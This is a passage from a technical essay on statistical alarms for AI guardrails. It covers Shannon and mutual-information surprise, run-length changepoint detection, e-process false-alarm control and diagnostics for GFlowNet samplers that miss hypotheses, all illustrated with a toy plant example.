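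Other measures of poor prediction carry much the same information as Shannon surprise. State prediction error, for example, is one minus the probability of the observation. It ranks observations in the same order as Shannon surprise, but gives nearly equal scores to very unlikely observations, where differences matter most for a guardrail. Events with probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million score 0.999 and 0.999999, while their Shannon surprises are 6.9 and 13.8.

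### Mutual information surprise

Wang and colleagues argue that both older families of measures fail machines that explore on their own, such as robotic laboratories. In their view, Shannon surprise mistakes rarity for knowledge and Bayesian surprise grows stubborn. Both look at observations one at a time, and both can only report that surprise is high, never that learning has stalled. Their replacement asks how much a system's inputs reveal about its outputs. For an input $x$ and an output $y$, the mutual information is

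$$I(x;y)=H(y)-H(y\mid x),$$

the amount by which knowing the input reduces the uncertainty about the output. Mutual information surprise is the change in the estimate of this quantity when $m$ new observations join $n$ old ones:

$$\mathrm{MIS}=\hat I_{n+m}-\hat I_n.$$

If the true mutual information has not changed, then with a probability of at least $1-\rho$ the surprise lies within

$$\ln\frac{n+m}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{\sqrt{2m\ln(2/\rho)}\,\ln(n+m)}{n+m}.$$

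The range is centred above zero because the estimate tends to grow with the data. The theorem assumes far more possible values than observations, so nearly every observation looks unique, and each new one makes the inputs seem more informative. With 1,000 old observations, 20 new ones and $\rho=0.1$, the range runs from −0.05 to 0.09. A value below the range means the system is sampling the same region repeatedly or the process has become noisier. A value above it points to very aggressive exploration, less noise or new kinds of output. The bound covers only one choice of $m$, but the method tries many in succession.

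Wang and colleagues tested the measure on a process whose output is the last digit of its input. The system began with 100 examples from inputs between 0 and 30. The surprise stayed within its range when the system explored inputs up to 100. It fell below the range when the system observed the same input 100 times, or when random digits replaced the outputs. It rose above the range when the system moved quickly through inputs up to 500, when noise disappeared, and when a new region produced a new kind of output. The Shannon and Bayesian scores for single observations fluctuated erratically in most of these tests.

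In a larger simulation, ten moving sensors mapped pollution on a 50-by-50 grid while new sources appeared every 50 time steps. A policy based on mutual information surprise determined when to explore more and when to separate old data from new. Adding this policy to four existing methods of choosing where to measure reduced the average error by 24 to 76 per cent. Without the policy, the same four methods did worse even with 25 readings per step instead of ten.

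Wang and colleagues also tried a rule that discarded old data whenever the cumulative Shannon surprise exceeded 2.3. It fired constantly and increased the error severalfold. The rule never subtracts the entropy, which is the expected surprise, so the total eventually exceeds the threshold even when the model is perfect. At a plant that followed A, a single warm shift would trigger the rule, as would 22 steady shifts in a row, and it would fire about once every nine shifts. Its failure is therefore not evidence against Shannon surprise measured relative to its expected value.

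A more serious limitation for a guardrail is that mutual information surprise can miss an increase in dangerous outcomes. It can't be computed from the plant's log, which lists outcomes without inputs. But suppose the operators also recorded the load on each shift, and spikes became fifty times as common at every load. If load and outcome were independent both before and after the change, their mutual information would be zero throughout, and the measure would not detect the increase. Wang and colleagues intend it to ignore changes that leave the link between input and output equally strong. That suits a robot deciding where to explore, but a guardrail needs to detect such changes when they make a plant dangerous.

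### The run-length algorithm

Hypotheses that are adequate at first can become inadequate when the world changes, for example when a valve at the plant begins to fail. Statisticians call the moment of such a change a changepoint. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) introduced a method for finding changepoints as the data arrive. The method keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of observations since the last changepoint. The designer supplies the hazard $p_c$, the probability that a run ends at any given step. If the hazard is constant and the average run lasts 100 shifts, $p_c$ is 0.01.

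The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with a run length of zero, if the first observation opens a new run.
2. For each possible run length $r_{t-1}$, predict the next observation from the data in that run alone. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability that this prediction gave to the actual observation $x_t$.
3. Calculate the growth probability, which covers the case in which the run continues:
$$P(r_t=r_{t-1}+1,\,x_{1:t})=P(r_{t-1},\,x_{1:t-1})\,\pi_t\,(1-p_c).$$
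4. Calculate the reset probability, which covers the case in which the run has ended, whatever its length:
$$P(r_t=0,\,x_{1:t})=\sum_{r_{t-1}}P(r_{t-1},\,x_{1:t-1})\,\pi_t\,p_c.$$
5. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities of all run lengths sum to one.
6. Add the observation to the data of every continuing run, open an empty run that starts from the prior, and return to step 2.

The number of possible run lengths grows with each observation. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least probable ones when their combined probability is below a limit such as 0.0001, which keeps the average amount of computation per step constant.

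With a constant hazard, the probability of a run length of zero always equals the hazard, because growth and reset both use the same $\pi_t$. An alarm based on that probability would therefore never respond to the data. A run length of zero means that the next observation will open a new run, which cannot be inferred from the current observation. Evidence that the latest observation opened a new run appears in the probability of a run length of one.

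Modirshanechi and colleagues give a formula for the probability that a change occurred just before the latest observation. If $B$ is the Bayes factor surprise, this probability is

$$\gamma=\frac{mB}{1+mB},\qquad m=\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}.$$

Suppose only hypotheses A and B are available before and after a change. A spike has a probability of 0.001 under each, so $B$ is 1 and $\gamma$ equals the hazard, 0.01. An ordinary warm shift after the 100 shifts in variant one has a $B$ of 1.44 and raises $\gamma$ to 0.014. More spikes do not raise $\gamma$, because every possible run gives each spike the same probability of 0.001, and that factor cancels at step 5, as it did when Bayes' rule normalised the posterior.

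### Letting the spike rate vary

The fix is to give the algorithm a model in which each run has its own unknown spike rate, with all rates from 0 to 1 equally probable at the start. Suppose the current run is known to contain 98 shifts without a spike. The probability of a spike on the next shift is then 1/100 if the run continues and 1/2 if a new run has just begun. A spike is 50 times as probable under a new run, so observing one raises the probability of a change from 0.01 to 0.34.

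After the spike, the probability that anything has changed falls to 0.15 if the next shift has no spike and rises to 0.95 if it has another.

Making the rate a free parameter also removes the blind spot of Bayesian surprise. After the same 98 shifts, a spike moves the posterior over rates by 0.57 nats, while a shift without a spike moves it by only 0.00005 nats. *Online Bayesian changepoint detection for network Poisson processes with community structure* (2024) uses a related idea to monitor networks, looking for unusually large KL divergences between current and earlier posteriors for the rate of events.

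One of Adams and MacKay's three demonstrations used the dates of coal mine explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962. The model allowed any rate of these rare accidents within a run, and its inferred run lengths can be compared with the date of an 1887 law regulating mines. In the other two, they looked for shifts in the average of 4,050 measurements from a well and in the volatility of American share prices from 1972 to 1975. In the well data, the inferred run length dropped to zero close to the abrupt changes in the average. Adams and MacKay compared their plots with visible jumps or known events and did not report a rate of false alarms.

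However, an explanation can be missing even when nothing in the stream changes. C was true at the plant from the first shift, so the actual log contains no change to detect. A model with a free rate would learn that about one shift in twenty ends with a spike. Comparing that learned rate with the 0.001 in A and B would give the useful warning.

The result also depends on what each run's model can represent. Zheng and Mak (2025), in *BLAST*, extended the run-length method to camera images by first training the model on what edges and shapes normally look like. They illustrate the need for this with 35 pictures of a street, where a car appears in the sixteenth. Two standard statistics that ignore such structure rose only gradually after the car appeared. A neural detector used image features but did not account for its own uncertainty, and its statistic rose considerably before the car appeared.

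### Outliers and lasting changes

A single strange observation may be the first sign of a change or a one-off fault, such as a bad sensor reading. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a simulation in which the two are impossible to tell apart at first, because outliers and the first observations after a change come from the same uniform distribution between 0 and 100. Only later observations can help, because they gather around the new value after a change and around the old one after an outlier.

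*Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) points out that a changepoint model with no allowance for outliers may explain an extreme outlier by placing a change on each side of it. The paper's remedy is a heavy-tailed distribution, under which extreme values are less improbable and so give less evidence of a change.

Wendelberger, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers*, instead gave outliers their own distribution. Their satellite data contained occasional readings of clouds that the filters had missed. When the run-length algorithm detects a possible change, their method calculates the probability that one of the readings in a recent window came from the outlier distribution. If the probability exceeds 0.9, the method deletes that reading and recalculates.

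In nine simulated scenarios, each with one real change and one outlier, the ordinary algorithm reported about one false changepoint per run. The version with an outlier state reported between 0.02 and 0.32, and found the real change at least as often. On real data from 114 places in Myanmar, adding the outlier state cut false detections from 0.65 to 0.32 per place, but it also cut the share of real forest losses detected from 95 to 87 per cent. Wendelberger and colleagues warn that their dates for the real losses contain errors.

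The method suits satellite data because clouds are unrelated to deforestation, but at the plant a spike may be the hazard itself. Under C, spikes come about 20 shifts apart on average, so each tends to look like an isolated fault, and an outlier state could discard them one by one.

Rules that wait for several outliers in a row have the same weakness. *A Gaussian Process-based Streaming Algorithm for Prediction of Time Series* (2024) describes an algorithm that puts every reading more than three standard deviations from its prediction into a bucket. The algorithm signals a change when the bucket is full and empties the bucket after any ordinary reading. If the bucket held three readings and only spikes counted as outliers, a plant that followed C would wait more than 8,000 shifts on average for an alarm. Each high-load run before then would carry a 0.20 probability of harm. A running total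 of spikes would work better if its threshold accounted for repeated checks of the data.

### Slow drift and falling noise

Some changes are too gradual to produce much surprise. Suppose pressure readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of one unit, and the average rises by 0.01 units per shift. If a model re-estimates the average from the last 20 shifts, its estimate lags the true average by about a tenth of a unit. This lag raises the expected surprise per reading by roughly 0.006 nats above the entropy of 1.42 nats, while the surprise of individual readings varies with a standard deviation of 0.7 nats. After 300 shifts, the average has risen by three units, but the drift has not made any single reading look out of place. Changepoint models built for abrupt jumps are poorly suited to such a drift.

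A drop in noise can also go unnoticed because, as the paper on the bucket rule acknowledges, the less variable readings all stay well inside the three-standard-deviation limit. An alarm on Shannon surprise could catch this if it also fired when the average surprise was far below the entropy.

Drift is easier to see against a fixed reference. After 300 shifts, the average of the latest 20 readings would be 2.8 units above the average of the first 20, a difference of nearly nine standard errors. But comparing against a fixed reference also flags harmless changes. Forests look different in summer and winter, so Wendelberger and colleagues had to include the seasons in their model before looking for tree loss.

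## Controlling false alarms under continuous monitoring

If a hypothesis is true, the p-value at any one time fixed in advance has at most a 5 per cent chance of being below 0.05. But a guardrail has to check for an alarm after every shift. Suppose A is true and the alarm goes off whenever the p-value for the number of spikes so far is below 0.05. A single spike in the first 51 shifts sets it off, and the chance of at least one spike in that time is 5 per cent. Two spikes in about the first 355 shifts also set it off, as do three in about the first 817. The chance of a false alarm reaches about 9 per cent by shift 400 and 14 per cent by shift 2,000.

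This chance keeps rising towards certainty. Even if we checked the p-value only at shift 100,000, shift 10 million, shift 1 billion and so on, 99 per cent of the data at each look would be new. The looks would therefore be nearly independent, each with close to a 5 per cent chance of rejecting A, and after fourteen of them a false alarm would be more likely than not. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, note that group sequential designs avoid the problem by allowing only a few looks, on a rigid schedule. A guardrail using such a design would have no alarm between looks.

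### A bettor's wealth as evidence

*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes a measure of evidence that stays valid however often someone checks it. The measure is the fortune of a bettor who starts with one pound and bets against a hypothesis, staking everything in each round. The bettor can choose any bet that never pays a negative amount and that pays, on average, at most one pound per pound staked if the hypothesis is true. The bettor can't expect to profit if the hypothesis is true, so a large fortune is evidence against it.

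For example, a bettor who knows nothing about the plant might give each outcome of the first shift a probability of one third, and choose a bet that pays one third divided by the probability A gave to the outcome that occurs. The bet pays 0.37 for a steady shift, 3.37 for a warm one and 333 for a spike. The bet is fair under A, as it would be for any prediction the bettor made, because A's probabilities cancel when the payoffs are averaged and leave the bettor's, which sum to exactly 1.

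An e-process generalises the bettor's wealth. It is a running quantity that is never negative, and its expected value at the time of stopping is at most one under the hypothesis, for any stopping rule that uses only the data so far. Bounding the expected value at each fixed time is not enough, because someone could still wait to stop until the quantity happened to be large. Statisticians call methods that rely on this property anytime-valid, and *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys them.

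If $K_t$ is the bettor's wealth after $t$ rounds and the hypothesis is true, Ville's inequality states that

$$\Pr\big(K_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for some }t\big)\le\alpha.$$

This result gave the lower bound on the posterior probability of the true hypothesis. To prove it, suppose the bettor stops when the wealth first reaches $1/\alpha$, or at round $n$ if it hasn't by then. Stopping is the same as switching to a bet that always returns exactly the stake, so the average final wealth is still at most 1. If $p$ is the probability of reaching $1/\alpha$ by round $n$, the average final wealth is also at least $p/\alpha$, because the wealth is never negative. Therefore $p\le\alpha$ for every $n$, so the bound holds however long the game lasts.

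### The smallest-ratio alarm

A guardrail uses many hypotheses, so its alarm needs one game against each. The designers choose a flexible reference predictor $Q$, which gives a probability to each possible next observation using only the earlier ones. For every hypothesis $h$ that the guardrail uses, the alarm tracks the ratio

$$M_t(h)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{Q(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{P(x_i\mid h,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}$$

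and fires when the smallest of these ratios exceeds $1/\alpha$.

The false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ over the whole life of the plant. Suppose the true hypothesis $h^*$ is among those used. Then $M_t(h^*)$ is the wealth of a bettor against the truth, and the smallest ratio cannot be larger than it. Hence

$$\Pr\Big(\min_h M_t(h)>1/\alpha\ \text{for some }t\Big)\le\Pr\big(M_t(h^*)>1/\alpha\ \text{for some }t\big)\le\alpha.$$

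*Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) gave this argument for any set of hypotheses whose highest likelihood can be calculated. The basic method fits an alternative to half the data, then divides its likelihood on the other half by the highest likelihood that any hypothesis under test gives to that same half. The sequential version refits the alternative after each observation and uses it to predict the next. The paper calls the method universal because it needs no large-sample approximations or regularity conditions. Older tests lacked such a guarantee even for common problems such as deciding how many clusters a data set contains.

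The smallest ratio belongs to the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, so the posterior weights have no effect on the alarm. Adding a hypothesis can lower the smallest ratio but never raise it. If the sampler draws new hypotheses as data arrive, the alarm should keep every hypothesis it has ever received and score each one from the first shift. Otherwise the alarm could drop the true hypothesis after a run of data that happened to fit it poorly, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

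### The alarm at the plant

Suppose the reference predictor starts with a uniform prior over all possible values of the three outcome probabilities. If $n_x$ of the first $n$ shifts ended in outcome $x$, it gives that outcome a probability of $(n_x+1)/(n+3)$ on the next shift. Multiplying these predictions over the whole log gives

$$\frac{2\times 85!\times 10!\times 5!}{102!}\approx 2.55\times10^{-25}.$$

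Dividing by A's likelihood of $1.17\times10^{-29}$ gives a ratio of about 22,000. The ratio against B is about 450,000. With $\alpha=0.001$, the alarm fires once the smallest ratio exceeds 1,000, so it has fired by shift 100 whatever the order of the shifts.

The order of outcomes affects when the alarm first fires. The table is based on an assumed sequence in which every twentieth shift ends with a spike and the other outcomes occur in their usual proportions.

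| Shift | Spikes so far | Ratio against A | Ratio against B | Ratio against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.77 | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 2 | 7.6 | 25 | 0.02 |
| 60 | 3 | 98 | 600 | 0.014 |
| 80 | 4 | 1,400 | 16,000 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 5 | 22,000 | 450,000 | 0.008 |

Just before the fourth spike, the ratio against A is 29, so the alarm fires at shift 80. It fires in both variants because neither guardrail uses C. If the guardrail used C, the smallest ratio would be in the last column and the alarm would not fire. The reference predictor predicts less well than C because it has to learn the rates that C already specifies.

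### Testing every hypothesis or only their average

A simpler alarm would divide the reference predictor's likelihood by that of the guardrail's combined prediction, which averages over the hypotheses. This ratio is a Bayes factor, the factor by which the data change the odds between two models. In variant one, it reaches about 42,000 by shift 100. The Bayes factor is always at least as large as the smallest ratio, because an average likelihood cannot exceed the highest one, so this alarm never fires later than the smallest-ratio alarm.

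Its guarantee is weaker, however, because, as Chugg and colleagues point out, a Bayes factor against a set of hypotheses generally has an expected value of 1 only on average over the prior, and not under each hypothesis separately. In variant two with exact inference and $\alpha=0.01$, the combined prediction gives a spike on the first shift a probability of 0.00149. If that spike occurs, the Bayes factor is about 224, above the limit of 100. The spike occurs 5 per cent of the time when C is true, so the false-alarm rate under C is at least five times $\alpha$. The ratio against C alone would be only 6.7, so the smallest-ratio alarm would not fire.

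In general, averaging guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ divided by the prior probability of the true hypothesis. For C and $\alpha=0.01$, that bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. A false alarm under C would do little harm, because the high-load run is dangerous and the guardrail should refuse it anyway. But the run might be safe under a different low-prior hypothesis, and if that hypothesis were true, repeated false alarms would stop useful work.

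*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) identifies priors that protect every hypothesis when the problem has a suitable symmetry, such as testing whether a mean is zero when the scale of the measurements is unknown. For other problems, it describes a prior on the hypotheses under test that gives a weaker form of this guarantee. A guardrail's prior favours short hypotheses, so it is unlikely to be of either kind.

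In *Regularized e-processes*, Martin (2025) proposes a compromise in which the guarantee holds for every prior compatible with what the investigator knows. The evidence can then grow faster if the investigator knows that some hypotheses are implausible. If the investigator knows nothing, every prior is compatible and the full guarantee applies. At the plant, the designers could use firm engineering knowledge without relying on an exact prior of 0.01 for C, but overstating what they knew would invalidate the guarantee.

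A low ratio does not show that the hypotheses are sound. A bettor who only took bets that returned exactly the stake would never make money, however false the hypothesis was. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) considers a second, lower threshold on the Bayes factor, at which an experimenter stops looking for an effect. The bound on missed effects holds only on average over the prior on effect size, and for a guardrail that prior would have to describe faults that nobody has thought of.

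### Choosing the reference predictor

The false-alarm guarantee holds for any reference predictor, but the predictor determines which faults the alarm can find and how soon. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows, for a sequence with two outcomes, that raw observed frequencies are a poor choice. They give a probability of zero to any outcome not yet seen. At the plant, the first spike would reduce every ratio to zero, and no later evidence could raise it. Adding half an observation to each count avoids this and gives a ratio of about 26,000 against A, close to the 22,000 from the uniform prior.

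The predictor does not have to be a believable explanation of the data. Chugg and colleagues describe a test of random number generators that uses the compression program zip, although nobody thinks zip produced the bits being tested. If zip shortens a string of supposedly random bits by ten bits, the evidence against randomness is $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

A crude predictor can do better than a flexible one if it is designed for the right pattern. A predictor identical to A, except that spikes are ten times as common, would reach a ratio of 42,000 against A by shift 100, although its spike rate of 0.01 is only a fifth of the true rate. The designers can hedge by averaging the likelihoods of several predictors. If two predictors have equal weight, the ratio is at least half of what the better one would have reached alone. Averaging also lets the designers cover harms that produce other patterns.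 For example, the predictor with the uniform prior uses only the totals, so it would not respond to ten warm shifts in a row. To detect such a run, the designers could combine it with a predictor that takes account of the previous shift.

A long quiet period delays the alarm if the plant's behaviour then changes. Suppose the plant follows A for 1,000 shifts, with a single spike, and then follows C. By the time of the change, the ratio against A has fallen to about 0.00013, and the predictor has learned that spikes are rare. With spikes on every twentieth shift after the change, the alarm takes 220 shifts to fire instead of 80. The designers could reduce this delay to 160 shifts by dividing the initial pound among bettors who start at different shifts. If the bettor who starts at shift $k$ gets $1/(k(k+1))$ of the pound, the shares sum to one, so the guarantee still holds.

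### Dependent data and inexact likelihoods

The proof allows dependent observations and requires only that each round be fair given everything that came before. Every hypothesis must therefore supply the probability of the next observation given the past, which includes the AI system's own actions. Wasserman and colleagues make the same point with draws from an urn without replacement. The guarantee still holds if an agent adapts its behaviour to the data or an operator stops the plant after a bad week.

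Inexact likelihoods are a bigger problem. If a hypothesis contains hidden variables, its likelihood may be too hard to calculate. An estimate that is too low makes the ratio too high, so an unreliable estimate removes the guarantee on false alarms. Wasserman and colleagues show that an upper bound on the highest likelihood is enough to keep the false-alarm rate below $\alpha$, although a loose bound delays the alarm.

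The guarantee also requires one of the hypotheses to be exactly true. If all of them are slightly wrong, the alarm eventually goes off, even when the error is harmless. Suppose the plant followed A except that spikes came 1.2 times per thousand shifts instead of once. The alarm with $\alpha=0.001$ would take about 1.2 million shifts to detect the difference. That would hardly matter for a plant, but a system that logged a thousand observations a second would make 1.2 million of them in twenty minutes.

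### The price in power

The reciprocal of the smallest ratio is a p-value that stays valid however often the engineer checks it. At shift 100 it is about 1 in 22,000, while the single planned test of the spike count gave a p-value of 7 in 100 million. The alarm's evidence is weaker by a factor of about 650, partly because the alarm allows continuous checking and partly because its reference predictor was not aimed specifically at spikes.

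Wasserman and colleagues saw a similar loss in a simulation that tested for one cluster against two. A resampling test detected the second cluster more often than theirs but had no proven false-alarm rate. The loss is not always serious. Shi and Drton (2024), in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*, proved that as data accumulate, the smallest separation between such clusters that universal inference can detect shrinks at the same rate as it does for the classical likelihood ratio test.

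Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, measured how much less often a test detects a false hypothesis when it allows continuous monitoring. They used 100 readings from a bell curve with a true average of 0.3 standard deviations and tested the hypothesis that the average was zero. A conventional test, run once at the end, rejected the hypothesis 91 per cent of the time. A sequential likelihood ratio rejected it 79 per cent of the time when it used the true average, and 47 per cent when it estimated the average from the readings.

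Koning and van Meer recover the lost power by starting from the conventional test. After each observation, they calculate the probability, under the hypothesis being tested, that the final test will reject that hypothesis given the data so far. Suppose the plant's final test rejects A if there are at least three spikes in 100 shifts, which has a probability of 0.00015 under A. With a spike on every twentieth shift, the probability of rejection rises to 0.003 after the first spike, 0.058 after the second and 1 after the third, so the test rejects A at shift 60, 20 shifts before the smallest-ratio alarm fires. B has the same spike rate, so the test rejects it too. When the hypotheses give different probabilities, Koning and van Meer use the smallest.

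Holmes and Walker allow rejection as soon as the predicted probability passes a threshold slightly below one, and make the final test slightly stricter to compensate. In one comparison, the power was 0.90 for the conventional test, 0.91 for theirs with a slightly larger maximum sample, and 0.44 for an e-process. Applied to 15 months of records from a stroke trial with 19,397 patients, their method reached the trial's conclusion after 7 months.

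These methods need a planned final observation, which a guardrail doesn't have. If only two spikes had occurred by shift 100, the test would have ended without a rejection, and the designers would have had to set aside part of their false-alarm rate for the next 100 shifts. Koning and van Meer's partial solution is to stop early and use the current probability as the significance level of a new test. For example, the designers could start a new test at shift 40 with a level of 0.058.

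*Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the betting game but gives early rejections a higher reward. The paper proves that the best bet depends only on the time and the current wealth. The higher reward suits a guardrail, which needs its alarm early, but the method chooses its bets for one specified alternative. In variant one, the designers could supply only a stand-in for C, such as the predictor that makes spikes ten times as common, so the bets would be optimal for that stand-in instead of for C.

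## Checking whether the sampler has missed likely hypotheses

In variant two of the plant example, C is in the hypothesis space and has 99.998 per cent of the posterior after 100 shifts, but the sampler returns only A and B, which together have about 2 parts in 100,000. The predictive checks and sequential alarms would react to the plant's spikes, but engineers can also test the sampler itself. For any hypothesis, they can compute the prior times the likelihood and compare it with the probability that the sampler draws that hypothesis. The tests of this kind that take the least compute use only the sampler's own draws, and the faulty sampler gets a perfect score on them, so a test can catch the fault only if it looks for hypotheses outside those draws.

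### How a GFlowNet learns to draw hypotheses

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural sampler that builds an object step by step. It is designed to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given score, called the reward. For a guardrail, the objects are hypotheses, and the reward is the prior times the likelihood, $R(h)=P(h)\,P(D\mid h)$. The path from an empty start to a finished hypothesis is called a trajectory.

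A hypothesis with ten parts that can be added in any order has 3,628,800 trajectories, and the probability of drawing it is the sum of their probabilities. *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (2024) explains that a network cannot learn directly from the requirement that this sum equal $R(h)/Z$, because the sum has too many terms to compute and the normalising constant $Z$ is unknown.

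*Trajectory balance* (2022) replaces this requirement with a condition on single trajectories. The network learns a forward policy $P_F$, which gives the probability of each building step, and a backward policy $P_B$, which gives the probability of each step in taking a finished hypothesis apart. It also learns a number $Z_\theta$ as its estimate of $Z$. For a trajectory $\tau$ that ends in $h$, the trajectory balance condition is

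$$Z_\theta\,P_F(\tau)=R(h)\,P_B(\tau\mid h),$$

where $P_F(\tau)$ and $P_B(\tau\mid h)$ are the products of the step probabilities in each direction. Suppose the condition holds for every trajectory. The backward probabilities for $h$ sum to one, so adding up both sides over all trajectories to $h$ gives $Z_\theta\,q(h)=R(h)$, where $q(h)$ is the probability of drawing $h$. Adding up over all hypotheses then gives $Z_\theta=Z$. The network therefore draws hypotheses in the right proportions.

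During training, the network generates a trajectory from its current forward policy, or from a more random version of it, and adjusts all three quantities to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau)=\left(\ln\frac{Z_\theta\,P_F(\tau)}{R(h)\,P_B(\tau\mid h)}\right)^2.$$

Suppose a GFlowNet builds the plant's hypotheses in two steps. The first step sets whether spikes are rare or common, and the second sets how the other shifts are divided between steady and warm. "Rare" leads to A or B, and "common" leads to C. Each hypothesis has only one trajectory, so the backward probability is always 1. A correctly trained network would choose "common" with probability 0.99998 and have a $Z_\theta$ of $3.1\times10^{-25}$.

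The faulty network almost always chooses "rare", and has learned a $Z_\theta$ of $6.05\times10^{-30}$, the total for A and B alone. It still gives C a tiny probability, because a softmax gives every available step some chance, and the forward policy usually ends in one, as in *Avoid What You Know* (2026). If the network chooses "common" one time in a million, the loss is practically zero for A and B and about 609 for C. But C appears in only one training trajectory in a million, so the network's average loss is about 0.0006.

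*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) examines whether a small loss guarantees draws in close to the right proportions. At the plant, a small loss does not guarantee this if it is averaged only over the network's own trajectories. More training would eventually help, but the bound on the number of training trajectories in Yu's *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) grows with the largest ratio of a trajectory's target probability to its sampling probability, and for C that ratio is about a million.

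Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025), in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, show how a network can get stuck like this on a very simple problem. The network moves along a chain of 100 states and can stop at any of them. The two end states each have a reward of 101 and the rest have a reward of 1, so about a third of the draws should come from the far end. A network that chooses at random reaches the far end with probability of about $10^{-30}$, and training it to stop at the near end makes it even less likely to get there. The network first reached the far end after about 190,000 trajectories.

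### Importance weights and effective sample size

The importance weight of a drawn hypothesis is its reward divided by the probability of drawing it, $w(h)=R(h)/q(h)$. If the sampler is correct, every weight equals $Z$. A weight above $Z$ means the sampler draws that hypothesis too rarely.

For a GFlowNet, $q(h)$ is a sum over too many trajectories to list. *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) writes it as an average over trajectories from the backward policy, which a program can estimate from a sample:

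$$q(h)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_B(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\frac{P_F(\tau)}{P_B(\tau\mid h)}\right].$$

An option that takes less compute is to weight each trajectory by $w(\tau)=R(h)\,P_B(\tau\mid h)/P_F(\tau)$. The training loss is then the squared difference between $\ln w(\tau)$ and $\ln Z_\theta$. A network with a low loss on its own trajectories therefore has nearly equal weights on them, so checking those weights adds little information beyond the loss.

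The usual summary of the weights is the effective sample size. As a fraction of the $n$ draws, it is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The normalized effective sample size equals 1 if all the weights are the same and falls to about $1/n$ if one weight is far larger than the rest. It takes little computation because it needs only the rewards and probabilities of hypotheses already drawn.

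At the plant, the faulty sampler draws A with probability 0.954 and B with probability 0.046. Their rewards in variant two are $5.8\times10^{-30}$ and $2.8\times10^{-31}$. Dividing each reward by its draw probability gives a weight of $6.05\times10^{-30}$ for both, so the effective sample size is 1.00, the highest possible value. A sampler that drew A and B equally often would get only 0.55, although it would miss just as much of the posterior.

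Suppose the sampler has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing C each time. C's weight is then about 50 billion times the others, and a single C among 1,000 draws would cut the effective sample size score from 1.00 to 0.001. But 99.9 per cent of samples of that size would not contain C, and their score would stay at 1.00.

*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026), a September preprint, demonstrates the same failure on a target made of eight bell-shaped clusters in 16 dimensions. Xu constructed a sampler that reproduces one cluster exactly and never visits the other seven. Its effective sample size was about 0.99, although it missed 87 per cent of the probability. Some trained networks that covered two of the eight clusters also had effective sample sizes between 0.91 and 0.97 while missing 78 to 87 per cent. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation*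 (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2026) calls such a score a fake effective sample size.

Xu also proves that more draws would not fix this. Suppose the sampler never leaves some region, and its log-probability for every point there is within $\delta$ of the correct value for that region. In the long run, the effective sample size is then at least $e^{-4\delta}$, no matter how much probability lies outside the region. With errors of up to 1 per cent inside the region, the effective sample size is at least 0.96.

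### The Pareto k-hat

The effective sample size depends on all the weights, but the largest ones matter most. If a sampler draws some important hypotheses too rarely, a few huge weights can dominate an average, and the next draw may have an even larger one. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2017) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest weights, using about 95 of them when there are 1,000 draws.

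The fitted shape parameter, $\hat k$, estimates how slowly the tail of the weights falls off. For example, if the target falls off as $e^{-x/3}$ and the sampler as $e^{-x}$, the true value of $k$ is 2/3. Below 0.5, the weights have a finite variance and weighted averages converge at the usual rate. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the variance is infinite, but averages are still usable if the largest weights are replaced by smoothed values from the fitted curve. Above 0.7, convergence is too slow to be practical, and Vehtari and colleagues recommend that software warn the user.

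Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, use the same number to judge whether an approximate posterior is close to the true one. They accept the approximation if $\hat k$ is below 0.7. In one of their tests, a fast method analysed 7,129 features of leukaemia samples in minutes, while a standard sampling algorithm took hours. The fast method's $\hat k$ was 9.8, and it had missed one of the two peaks in the distribution of an important quantity.

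However, $\hat k$ is unlikely to reveal a missing peak that is well separated from the sampler's draws. Yao and colleagues describe a posterior with 80 per cent of its probability in one narrow peak and 20 per cent in another. An approximation that fits either peak perfectly has constant weights, so $k$ is 0, which is why they call their diagnostic local. At the plant, A and B have identical weights, so their distribution has no tail to fit.

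A second criticism applies even when the sampler has missed nothing. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2020), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, argue that a low $\hat k$ shows only that the draws are good enough for reweighting, so the approximation may still be inaccurate without it. They compared two approximations for a study of treatment effects at eight schools. The one with the lower $\hat k$ (0.40, against 0.55) had the larger error in its standard deviations (0.25, against 0.03). After reweighting, the errors were 0.02 and 0.03. In a regression example, an approximation with a $\hat k$ of 0.34 was badly wrong about how two coefficients varied together, and reweighting removed most of that error too.

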